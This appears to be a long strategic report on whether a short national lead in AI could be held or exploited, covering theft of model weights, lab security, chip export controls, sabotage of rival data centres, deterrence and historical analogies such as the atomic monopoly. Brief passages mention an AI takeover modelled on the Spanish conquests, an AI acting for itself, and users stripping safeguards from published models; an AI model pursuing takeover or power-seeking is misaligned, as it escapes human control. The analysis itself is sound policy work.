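| New sensors and accurate missiles | By the mid-2030s | Pimpale | No |
| Missile defence against a large arsenal | About two years of lead, or by the mid-2030s | Aschenbrenner, Pimpale | No |
| More and better chips | About 12 months to double the stock, years for new factories | Davidson and colleagues | No |
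| Outgrowing the rival | About 3 to 9 years if growth starts at 10% to 30% a year | Calculated from Forethought's equation | No |

Finding the rival's weapons with existing data comes closest to being possible within months, but theft of the model would especially undermine this approach. With a copy, the rival could search satellite images for its own launchers, then move or disguise the ones the model found until the model stopped finding them. This test would be imperfect because the rival wouldn't have the leader's secret sensor data. But the rival knows where its launchers are, so it could check the model's answers in a way the leader can't.

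## Could a short lead be used to shut the rival out?

Disarming a nuclear rival or outgrowing its economy would probably take longer than the rival needs to steal the weights. A leader could pursue a more modest goal and use its head start to prevent the next theft or make a stolen copy nearly useless. That would gain time without requiring the leader to dominate anyone. Better security lengthens the time before a theft, and a shortage of chips lengthens the time the rival needs to put a stolen model to use.

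Neither stops the rival from building an equally good model itself, so a leader that wants a longer lead also has to slow the rival's research.

### Securing the weights

Dean estimates that getting from SL3 to SL5 would take twelve months. He already assumes AI with superhuman hacking skills and full US government support, so better AI alone is not a reason to shorten the estimate.

Some protection against theft could come sooner. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain closes many of the fast internet connections out of its data centres after Agent-2 is stolen. Its next model is about ten terabytes, and the scenario assumes that a similar theft would now take more than three months. The limit barely slows OpenBrain's research. It would not reliably stop a top-priority state operation, but American intelligence agencies expect to detect one in advance.

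If research runs at ten times the recent rate, a model that takes three months to steal is already behind by what used to be 2.5 years of progress when it arrives. But the delay depends on the size of the file. Stealing ten terabytes in three months means copying about 3.3 terabytes a month. Dean expects more efficient methods to shrink frontier models to five terabytes by December 2027, and stealing one at the same speed would take only six weeks.

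A limit on outgoing data also doesn't protect ideas, since losing even a kilobyte of the most valuable notes would be a serious leak, according to Dean. Ten participants in a 2025 security workshop estimated a 51% chance that at least one of 200 top researchers on a US government AI project would be a foreign spy or coerced, even if the government chose the staff to avoid this. Their estimate for a Chinese project was 32%.

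According to Anthropic, its AI model Mythos Preview helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in April 2026 than in the whole of 2025. But finding bugs can't show that none are left. Formal verification can rule out particular kinds of bug by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification.

Formal verification used to be too slow for most software. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a few weeks of work with a partner called Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Rocq, a program that checks proofs, confirmed the results, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning.

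EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantee is narrow. For 239 specified ways of running the libraries, the program will not crash, misuse memory or fail its own checks on any input under 64 MB. The proofs assume a single-threaded program on a simulated type of chip with a fixed amount of memory. They don't rule out other bugs, and Claude could not prove some targets at all. An AI lab runs far more complicated software across thousands of machines.

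*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* points out that even with a complete proof, an attacker can exploit a difference between the specification and the real world, or a side channel, meaning information that leaks through something like a program's running time. One tester attacked a verified version of the compression library zlib and found a memory flaw in the underlying software, which the proof did not cover.

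Anthropic's security researchers expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the end, but think attackers could benefit first if labs release models carelessly. They compare AI with fuzzers, tools that feed a program many odd inputs until it breaks. Fuzzers helped attackers, but are now a standard part of defence.

AI may well do the software part of securing the lab within a six-month lead. Moving researchers to a secure site, vetting them and finding any spies among them seem much harder to speed up.

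### A lock fitted too late

Better security protects only the models that the rival hasn't stolen yet. Suppose that a leader's security project takes twelve months, that theft is equally likely at every moment until the project ends, and that it is impossible afterwards. Without the project, the theft lag would average six months. The chance of keeping the decisive model then depends on when the leader starts:

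| Start of the security project | Time the decisive model is exposed | Chance that nobody steals it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months before the model exists | None | 100% |
| 9 months before | 3 months | 61% |
| 6 months before | 6 months | 37% |
| When the model exists | 12 months | 14% |

The difference between the rows matters more than the 100%, which is true only by assumption. A leader has to start paying for top-level security about a year before it has anything decisive to protect, when the cost looks hardest to justify.

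Waiting for a theft to prompt the security work does no better. Dean's ten respondents put the chance that the US government would learn of a theft within a month at 47%. If the stolen model was very good at hacking, they put the chance that the government would then raise security to SL5 within six months at 33%. Multiplying the two gives about a 15% chance of both.

Stopping further theft can still be worthwhile after the rival has stolen one model, because it keeps the rival from catching up again and again. In the earlier example, the leader has five times the rival's chips, progresses at ten times the recent rate and starts level with a rival that has just stolen its model. After six months, the leader is 2.8 years of progress ahead. A second theft would close that gap, but without one it grows to 5.5 years after twelve months. If the leader progressed at only twice the recent rate,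 the gap after twelve months would be 1.1 years.

Shutting the rival out late is much less useful if the advantage depends on crossing a threshold. A rival whose stolen model can already design a weapon that nobody can defend against has little need for the next version.

### Denying the rival chips

Export controls limit how many copies of a stolen model the rival can run and how fast it can improve them. The United States already restricts sales to China of the best AI chips and of the machines that make them. Anthropic's May 2026 paper on 2028 argues that Chinese labs get round the controls in several ways:

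- **Smuggling.** US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.
- **Renting.** Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. This is legal, because the controls cover the sale of chips and not their use from a distance. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January to close the loophole, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.
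- **Distillation.** Chinese labs train on the answers of American models.

The paper describes two versions of 2028, which differ in whether Washington closes these routes.

| | Washington tightens the controls | Washington leaves the loopholes |
|---|---|---|
| American lead in models | 12 to 24 months, and growing | A few months |
| Chips | The gap widens and smuggling gets harder | China uses licensed, smuggled and rented American chips |
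| Use of AI | American AI supports much of the world economy | China puts slightly weaker models to work faster and sells cheap data centres abroad |
| Hacking | The US and its allies push Chinese hackers out of their networks | Chinese military hackers get into more critical infrastructure |

These are illustrations, and the paper gives no probabilities for them. Anthropic has an interest in the first, since it competes with the Chinese labs, loses business to distillation and would profit from its third recommendation, that the government promote exports of American AI. The paper also leaves out middle cases, such as tight controls that China overcomes.

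Still, the lower end of the 12 to 24 months looks achievable. Moonshot expected to take at least twice as long between major releases without computing power abroad. If that meant progress at half the leader's speed, a rival now six months behind would be 12 months behind after one year and 18 after two, measured by how long ago the leader was at the rival's level. Research may slow less than releases do, though the leader may also speed up.

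Chip controls take time to have an effect, because chips already in China keep working for years. Rented chips are the exception, because a government with the legal power could cut off a foreign data centre's Chinese customers within days. Cutting off rentals is therefore the part of this route best suited to a short lead.

Distillation would be harder to stop. CNAS says the companies involved hide behind resellers, who reopen under new names when shut down. Each American firm sees only part of the traffic, and firms hesitate to share warning signs because of antitrust and privacy law. The Commerce Department doesn't count answering a foreign customer's queries as exporting a controlled item. CNAS wants legal guidance that lets firms share these signs, and sanctions, first on the resellers and then on Chinese developers if they carry on. It also wants to keep the chip controls, because a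 developer needs computing power to turn distilled answers into a better model.

None of this protects the weights, and a 24-month lead lasts that long only if nobody steals the model in the meantime. Anthropic's main explanation of how China keeps up covers chips and distillation but not stolen weights. Closing the other routes would make theft more attractive, since it would be the quickest way left to catch up. Scarce chips would then limit what the thief could do with the copy, which is a good reason to use the controls alongside security but not in place of it.

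### Disabling the rival's computers

A leader that can't keep its model secret could try to stop the rival from running it. The leader might use cyberattacks to corrupt the rival's research or shut down its data centres, or it might physically attack the data centres.

In *AI 2027*, the American president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation for the theft of Agent-2. The attacks do no serious immediate damage because China has already disconnected its main site from outside networks. Dean estimated for the scenario that American sabotage slows Chinese AI progress by only 3% in April 2027 but by 40% in December, when American AI is far better at hacking. Chinese sabotage slows the Americans by no more than 5%.

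A 40% slowdown that lasts three months sets the rival back about five weeks. That would matter in a race with a two-month lead, but the stolen copy would still be useful.

Gaining even one month through sabotage seems to require a large lead. Dean asked ten respondents how good American AI would have to be to gain an extra month within three months through sabotage, if Chinese AI could handle hacking tasks that take a top team one day. On average, they said it would have to handle tasks that take such a team about 23 days.

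Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February that hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a six-month lead gives an advantage of about 2.4 times, and an advantage of 23 times would take a lead of about 21 months. This is rough, because the two measures of hacking ability differ. If progress were ten times as fast, a two-month lead would be enough. Sabotage is therefore a poor option with today's lead but a plausible one during an intelligence explosion.

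Physical attacks don't require better AI, but they are acts of war. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) suggests that as armies come to depend on AI, data centres could become military targets like airfields and missile silos. Attackers might also target supply chains, or stir up local opposition to data centres and the power and water projects that serve them.

The main question is how a nuclear-armed rival would react. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage in AI to deter aggression and make Beijing more willing to cooperate on safety. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that a state whose sovereignty is threatened might risk nuclear war to stop a competitor from getting powerful AI. Anthropic's view is more convincing for a modest lead that the rival expects to close. It is much less convincing if the leader is openly trying to shut the rival out for good, and bombing the rival's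 data centres would leave little doubt about that aim.

A government could also threaten milder punishment. Gekker and colleagues describe a US strategy that commits the country to responses such as sanctions if someone steals model weights. It consists of a detailed, largely secret plan and a short public statement. This might deter a theft but would do little about a copy the rival already has.

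### How the rival could reply

A leader that starts tightening its security gives the rival a reason to steal the weights sooner. In *AI 2027*, China waits for Agent-2 and steals it, but Russia tries to steal the same model and fails because it waited too long and hadn't placed its spies well. A state that saw a leader begin a twelve-month security project would have twelve months to act and would probably put more effort into theft, whereas the table above assumes a constant risk. The leader therefore has reason to do as much as possible before announcing anything, although hiring guards and moving hundreds of researchers is hard to hide.

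A rival that expects tighter chip controls can buy, smuggle and store as many chips as possible beforehand, so a ban announced a year in advance may leave the rival with more chips when the leader most needs it to have fewer.

China's slower response is to make its own chips. Anthropic thinks China is making little progress on the hardest parts of the supply chain. China has no access to the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and it can't mass-produce the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic also admits that gaps in the export controls on older machines and their servicing help Chinese chipmakers. The controls therefore seem likely to hold for the few years that matter to a short lead, but a leader whose plans take until the mid-2030s can't count on them.

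China could also threaten the leader's chip supply. In *AI 2027*, the Taiwanese company TSMC still makes more than 80% of American AI chips in August 2027, and Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan once they see they are losing.

A rival that had stolen a model but lacked the chips to exploit it could publish the weights. Anyone with enough computing power could then run the model, and the leader would face many competitors instead of one. No later security measure could undo this. The rival would lose its own exclusive access, and publishing would help terrorists as well as governments, since Anthropic notes that users can strip the safeguards from a published model, so it looks like a last resort. But the threat might influence a leader whose plan depends on being the only one with the model, and Chinese labs have often published strong models of their own for ordinary commercial reasons.

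Finally, the rival could threaten sabotage in return. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that superpowers will act to disable any project that threatens to dominate them, because none will accept a large disadvantage in AI. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They hope that no state will bid for a monopoly if every state knows that doing so will provoke an attack on its data centres.

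MAIM works only if states can see and reach each other's projects. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) point out that security would have to be good enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the work. They think security may meet both conditions while frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but could stop doing so later. A leader that reached SL5 would break the arrangement and, as Katzke and Futerman warned, make an open attack more likely.

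Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the threat deters only those who believe it. A government that doubted its project was at risk would carry on, and the other side would have to attack or back down. They also worry that a state trying to stay competitive under such a regime would want AI that strongly favours its owner and polices rivals, which could encourage the power-seeking that makes AI hard to control. They consider escalation a serious drawback of deterrence, but a race could escalate too, and they could not determine which is more likely to end in nuclear war.

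## What do short technological leads in history show?

Much of the argument about AI leads rests on comparisons with earlier weapons, above all the atomic bomb. The table lists five short leads that one great power held over another, none of which ended in anything like world domination.

| Lead | How long it lasted | What ended it | What the leader did with it | Whether the gain lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
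| Atomic bomb, US over USSR, from 1945 | 49 months | Soviet work, speeded by theft | Bombed Japan, then built a small stockpile | Lost the monopoly, kept a lead in numbers |
| Hydrogen bomb, US over USSR, from 1952 | 9 or 37 months | Mostly independent Soviet work | Built a huge arsenal | Until the Soviet build-up of the 1960s |
| HMS Dreadnought, Britain over Germany, from 1906 | 3 to 5 years | Copying, backed by strong German industry | Built more battleships than Germany | Lost the lead in quality, kept the lead in numbers |
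| Tanks, Britain over Germany, from 1916 | 18 months | Captured tanks and a few German ones | Attacked with dozens, later with hundreds | Helped to win the war, but gave no lasting lead |
| Reading naval Enigma, Britain over Germany, from 1941 | About 4 years, with a 10-month gap | The end of the war | Steered convoys away from submarines | Yes |

### The American atomic monopoly

Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates the American atomic monopoly from the Trinity test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Soviet spies had started work long before Trinity. In the summer of 1941, a committee of British physicists concluded that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. A Soviet agent got the report to Moscow by October, the same month Roosevelt heard about it.

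Nobody in Moscow acted on it. David Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet bomb, gives two reasons in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). The German army was approaching the city, and Beria, head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small research project a year later. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Soviet leaders still felt no urgency just before Trinity, although they were well informed about the Manhattan Project. Hiroshima changed that, and two weeks later Stalin made the bomb the state's top priority.

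By then the Soviets already had the design. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, described the plutonium bomb to them in detail in June 1945, a month before the Americans tested it, according to a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books. In the terms this report uses for AI models, the theft lag was about minus one month and the absorption time was 50 months.

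The Soviets spent most of those 50 months building an industry. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had secretly gained control of 97% of the world's known uranium, and Gordin thinks this slowed the Soviets significantly. In August 1945 they did not know where their uranium would come from. They found 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific head, thought had saved a year on the first experimental reactor. In 1946 they found large deposits in Saxony. By 1951 the Soviet project employed over 600,000 people, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it.

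Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet Union are fairly consistent. A newspaper report from the time, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, says Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. The Federation of American Scientists cited estimates of about two years for all the Western scientists who passed on secrets. If these are right, the US monopoly would have lasted five or six years without the theft, which shortened it by between a fifth and a third. The intelligence helped because the Soviet Union already had physicists who could use it. Holloway thinks they could have built a bomb without it, but more slowly.

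The Americans had little idea how long their nuclear lead would last. In autumn 1945 Groves's estimates ranged from 5 to 20 years. In September 1948 the CIA put the probable date of a Soviet bomb at mid-1953. Gordin points out that people with access to the most secrets tended to make the longest estimates, and that none explicitly allowed for Soviet spies. Groves was right about the obstacles but underestimated Stalin's willingness to sacrifice everything else to overcome them. A leader in AI that relied on its rival's shortage of chips could make a similar mistake.

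Some of the spying stayed secret for much longer than the US atomic monopoly lasted. Klehr and Haynes, in *Project SOLO and Seborers* (2019), identified Oscar Seborer as a Soviet spy at Los Alamos about 70 years after he spied there.

### Why the monopoly did not lead to domination

The American atomic monopoly was weak in practice. The United States had nine atomic bombs at the end of 1946, 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 at the end of 1948, when only about 30 bombers could carry them. A military committee led by the Air Force general Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. In May 1949 the committee reported that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet troops could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe.

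Some people proposed using the American atomic monopoly while it lasted. Groves wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country got far enough to be a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of the bomb. The idea never became policy. The United States was tired of war and was sending its soldiers home, and forecasts that the Soviets were years away from a bomb made the matter seem less urgent than it was.

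The best-known public calls for preventive war came after the U.S. nuclear monopoly had ended. In August 1950 the Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested that Americans should be willing to start a war to secure peace. The White House disowned the speech, and Truman said a week later, "We do not believe in aggressive or preventive war." The Air Force suspended the head of its war college for saying he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. NSC-68, a government strategy paper from that spring, had rejected a surprise attack because it would be morally repugnant to many Americans and was unlikely to work.

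The monopoly did not give Washington much diplomatic power either. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, hoped to use the bomb to pressure Moscow. Stalin expected this, and told his colleagues that the Americans would keep trying to intimidate them if intimidation ever seemed to work. He blockaded West Berlin in 1948, before the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb.

The American advantage in destructive power became far greater after the monopoly ended. Holloway describes a study from Sarov, the Russian weapons laboratory, which found that the roughly 1,000 fission bombs the United States had in 1953 would not have won a war against the Soviet Union. By 1957 the Americans had about 5,000 weapons, some of them hydrogen bombs, and could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert. The Soviet stockpile was perhaps a tenth as large. The Americans had lost their exclusive knowledge years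 before but still had far more factories.

### The hydrogen bomb

The American lead in hydrogen bombs lasted nine months or three years, depending on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. On 1 November 1952 the Americans tested Mike, an 80-ton refrigerated device that yielded over ten megatons but that no aircraft could carry. In August 1953 the Soviets tested the Sloika, or "layer cake", which a bomber could carry but which yielded only 0.4 megatons and was hard to make much more powerful. In November 1955 they tested a bomb that worked on the same principle as Mike and yielded 1.6 megatons.

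Theft did much less to end this lead. Fuchs had passed on the American ideas of 1946, which turned out not to work. According to Holloway, the Soviets set up two groups in 1948 and gave the stolen information to only one of them. Andrei Sakharov, who was in the other group, came up with the layer cake design without it. His group also checked the first group's design and concluded that it would fail.

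An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists asked whether the Soviets must have had another source on the hydrogen bomb, since they succeeded so quickly and Fuchs's information was misleading. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, studied newer Soviet documents and found no sign of one. In November 1955, Soviet scientists were still unsure whether the American bombs worked on the same principle as theirs, which is hard to explain if they had stolen the idea.

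The Americans also shortened this lead themselves. Soviet scientists recommended a hydrogen bomb project in the summer of 1949, but Beria did nothing. Truman publicly ordered work on an American hydrogen bomb at the end of January 1950, and within a month Stalin had signed decrees for a Soviet one.

### HMS Dreadnought

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2019, *International Security*) uses the British battleship Dreadnought as an example of a weapon that was easy to copy. The ship entered service in 1906, was faster than earlier battleships, and had the firepower of two or three of them. It made every other battleship obsolete, and Britain had the most to lose because it had the largest fleet of older ones.

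Germany matched Britain's design for a battleship with only big guns within three to five years, after little more than a decade of building modern warships. It could have started sooner, because its navy had known about the idea since 1903, but Admiral Tirpitz feared the cost and German yards kept working on older designs until late 1905. Once Germany started, its steel and chemical industries gave it better armour and shells than Britain's. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the British hit with 2.45% of their shots and the Germans with 2.3%.

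Britain kept control of the sea even after Germany built modern battleships of its own, because Britain had more shipyards and used them. At Jutland it had 28 modern battleships to Germany's 16. The German fleet went home and the British blockade continued. An AI leader whose model has just leaked would be in a similar position if it had several times as many chips as its rival.

### Tanks

Britain first used tanks on the Somme on 15 September 1916. It had 49 ready, and about a third of them failed to reach the start line. At Cambrai in November 1917, more than 400 tanks broke through the German lines, but the Germans won back most of the ground within three weeks. Germany introduced its own tank in March 1918, 18 months after the first British tank attack, and built only about 20. It used more captured British tanks than German ones, and relied mainly on artillery to stop enemy tanks.

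The Allies had hundreds of tanks by the summer of 1918, which helped them win, but most broke down or were knocked out by German guns within days of an attack. Armies also had to learn how to combine tanks with infantry, artillery and aircraft. Germany learned this better than anyone between the wars. In 1940 it defeated France, even though France had at least as many tanks and they were often better armoured.

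The political scientist Michael Horowitz offers a general explanation for cases like this in *The Diffusion of Military Power*. To adopt a military innovation, a state needs both the money to buy or build it and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and fights. Stealing weights saves a rival most of the money, apart from the cost of chips, but doesn't help it change its organisation.

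Horowitz's second condition applies to the leader too. Britain used tanks for a year and a half before Germany had any of its own, and spent much of that time learning how to use them. An AI leader with a ten-month head start could easily spend much of it learning how to use its model.

### A secret the rival never discovered

Codebreaking probably helped its owner more than any other lead in the table. In mid-1941, British codebreakers, building on Polish work, began to read much of the German navy's radio traffic, which was encrypted with the Enigma machine. The British used this intelligence to steer convoys away from submarines and later to find and sink the submarines. Harry Hinsley, the official historian of British wartime intelligence, estimated that codebreaking shortened the war by at least two years.

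The British lead in codebreaking was always fragile. In February 1942 the German submarine service added a fourth rotor to its Enigma machines, and the British could not read its messages again until December. Another such change might have shut them out for good. The Germans investigated several times whether the enemy was reading Enigma, and each time they decided the machine was safe.

The theft cap applies only if a rival knows what it lacks and goes after it. Germany could not steal or copy Britain's codebreaking because it did not know about it. AI could give a leader the same kind of advantage by breaking into a rival's networks or finding its missile launchers in old satellite pictures, provided the leader used this ability without revealing it. Britain still needed ships and aircraft to act on what its codebreakers learned, and the secret did leak, though to an ally. John Cairncross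 gave the Soviets decrypted messages, and almost certainly the 1941 report on the atomic bomb as well.

### Conquests by small forces

In the essay that makes the 30-year argument, Kokotajlo points out that small, technologically advanced nations have regularly beaten huge empires. In a later essay, he uses the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru as precedents for an AI takeover. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro's force of 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Spain ruled both regions for about three centuries.

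Many historians think the weapons explain less than they seem to. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Matthew Restall stresses disease, divisions among the native peoples, and the Spaniards' steel swords. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the new emperor. Tens of thousands of native allies, above all from Tlaxcala, fought beside Cortés and vastly outnumbered his Spaniards. In Peru, Atahualpa had just won a civil war that followed the previous emperor's death, possibly in an epidemic. The last Inca stronghold held out until 1572.

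The precedent still has some value despite these objections. Cortés found his allies and won them over, and a state with much better AI might also be good at exploiting a rival's internal divisions. But he did not plan the smallpox epidemic, and without it his force might well have failed. The cases support the claim that a small, well-equipped force can bring down a divided empire when other circumstances favor it. Rivals such as the United States and China know a great deal about each other, whereas the Aztecs and Incas had never seen guns or horses.

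A colonial army could also lose when its opponents got modern weapons. The Ethiopian emperor Menelik II bought large numbers of rifles, some of them from Italy, and his army defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896. Italy invaded again in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas, won, and held the country for five years.

### Why stolen blueprints have not been enough

Gilli and Gilli argue that copying weapons has become much harder since the days of the Dreadnought. An imitator needs an industry that can make the weapon and the knowledge of its original makers, and both have become harder to get as weapons have become more complicated. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 runs on 5.6 million.

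The Soviet Union faced the first obstacle. It learned from the spy John Walker and his accomplices how the US Navy made its very quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them.

Much of the makers' knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and can't fully write it down. Gilli and Gilli quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Even the original maker can lose such knowledge. The US Navy needed ten years and over $90 million to reproduce a nuclear warhead material code-named Fogbank, because few records existed and nearly all the experts had left.

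One modern case is China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011, including designs for stealth fighters. China also obtained the wreck of an F-117, an earlier stealth aircraft. It spent some $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015. But when its own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, about 20 years after work began, it had older and weaker engines than planned. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) notes that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for a fighter with only one engine.

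Imitation did not save China much money either. Gilli and Gilli cite a price of $100 million to $120 million for each J-20, against $143 million for an F-22, which is a better aircraft. They call this a saving of 14% to 20%, but their figures work out to 16% to 30%.

Fighter jets are among the hardest weapons to copy, so this case may exaggerate how hard copying is in general. The case has also weakened with time. Testimony published in 2014 in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* argued that better manufacturing, combined with foreign technology obtained through trade and spying, was improving Chinese weapons. In 2025 Pakistan said it had shot down Indian jets with Chinese-made fighters, and The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities* argued that China had caught up with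 the West or even overtaken it. The Spectator article is an opinion piece, and the result of one air battle depends on much more than the aircraft. Even if the article is right, China took decades to catch up.

### Why model weights may be easier to copy

Someone who steals a jet design still has to build the jet, but stolen weights are the finished product, and a copy is identical to the original. The thief can run the model without knowing why it works.

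Only about 4% of the Manhattan Project's money went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. Over 80% went to the plants that produced uranium-235 and plutonium. Fuchs could pass on the results of the design work, but the Soviets still had to make the material themselves. A thief who takes a model's weights gets the equivalent of the plutonium, because the weights are what the expensive training runs produced.

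Stolen model weights are also easier to check than stolen bomb designs. Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from, so he suggested promising ideas at seminars and let them do the research themselves. The bomb's designers had to check Fuchs's description step by step because they could not be sure it was reliable. A state that had stolen a model could run benchmark tests on it on the first day. The 50 months that the Soviets needed are therefore a poor guide to how long a state would take to put stolen weights to use, and the month or so that *AI 2027* assumes looks more reasonable for a rival that already has the chips.

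The older obstacles still apply to chips. China lacks the most advanced machines for printing circuits, much as the Soviet Union lacked precise milling machines, and stolen weights would not change that. Knowledge of how to build the next model is also partly tacit, though a stolen model might supply some of it. Gilli and Gilli thought in 2019 that AI could only complement human creativity and intuition in weapons design, which is probably now the weakest part of their argument.

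The same argument applies to anything the leader builds with its model. If AI helps to design a quieter submarine, a rival with the same model can get equally good design help but still has to build the submarine.

### Would a 30-year lead have been enough?

Kokotajlo claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. None of the leads in the table lasted more than about five years, so they don't provide a direct test of this claim, but his supporting examples do.

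He argued that, at sea, a single new ship could repeatedly have beaten an entire fleet of the older type. The American Civil War provides some support. On 8 March 1862 the Confederate ironclad Virginia destroyed two large wooden warships in an afternoon, while their shots bounced off its sides. But the next morning the Union's own ironclad, Monitor, fought it to a draw. The Union had started building ironclads partly because it had heard about the Confederate one.

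The claim is too strong for the Dreadnought. Two or three older battleships had as much firepower, and Britain and Germany each had many more than three. A fleet from 1876 would have been much easier to beat, since the Dreadnought could have fired from beyond its range. She carried about 80 shells for each of her ten big guns. At the British hit rate from Jutland, those 800 shells would have scored about 20 hits. She would have done better against slow ships at shorter range, but would still have had to return to port for more ammunition before she could destroy a large navy.

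Supplies are also the main objection to his most vivid example, in which the Germany of 1939 goes back in time to 1910. Its army and air force ran on oil. Germany used about 44 million barrels in 1938, imported most of them from overseas, and had about 15 million in storage when the war began, roughly four months' use. In 1910 the nearest large oilfields, in Romania and Austrian Galicia, together produced only about 20 million barrels a year. Almost two-thirds of the world's oil came from the United States. The factories of 1910 also could not have made spare parts for 1939 aircraft.

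A defender of the claim can reply that Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940 and would have beaten the French army of 1910 at least as fast, before running out of fuel. Germany could then have used western Europe's resources to keep fighting. That seems plausible for conquering Europe but much less so for the whole world, since an army that had conquered France would still have needed ships, fuel and years to occupy America.

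The objection matters less for a country that got 30 years ahead in its own time, because it would have built the industry its weapons needed. It might still depend on other countries for materials, as American AI companies depend on chips from Taiwan.

A lead that wins battles may still not be decisive. In 2001 the Taliban fought mostly with Soviet weapon designs that were decades old, and American-led forces and their Afghan allies took Kabul in about five weeks. Twenty years later the Americans left and the Taliban returned to power. The United States never used its full strength, and a more ruthless conqueror might have done better. But a lead large enough to defeat every army in the world might not be enough to govern it, and Bostrom's definition requires complete domination.

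The 30-year claim therefore looks roughly right about battles but doubtful about conquering the world. It compares whole economies at different dates, so we can infer little from it about a country that is 30 years ahead in one field and even with its rivals in the rest. None of these cases can show whether the necessary lead shrinks as progress speeds up.

### How much weight the cases can bear

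Five cases would be weak evidence even if they were a random sample of all the short leads in history. If every such lead had a 45% chance of bringing domination, five in a row would still fail about one time in 20. These five are also not a random sample, because they are all famous, they come from a period of about 50 years, and in each the rival was a great power with its own strong scientists and factories.

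None of the leaders seriously tried to dominate the world. The American nuclear monopoly is the only case in which anyone argued that a technological lead made this possible, and the government never tested the idea. Its choice not to attack is much stronger evidence of what democracies do soon after a terrible war than of what a different government, or an AI system acting for itself, would have done with more bombs.

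The cases also come from periods when people did all the research. No leader in the table could have made years of progress in the months before its rival caught up, so the cases can't show what would happen during an intelligence explosion.

These cases are more useful as evidence that production matters. Britain kept a larger fleet than Germany, and the United States a larger nuclear stockpile than the Soviet Union, for years after the rival had learned to make the same weapons. This supports the view that a leader with many more chips could stay ahead after a theft, although both rivals were still strong enough to be dangerous.

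Almost all the evidence on theft comes from the atomic bomb. Two differences between that case and AI matter most. Stolen weights are far easier to use than a stolen bomb design, so a thief should catch up much sooner than the Soviets did. But the leader's next model may be only months away, whereas the basic design of the plutonium bomb stayed useful for years after Fuchs gave it to Moscow.
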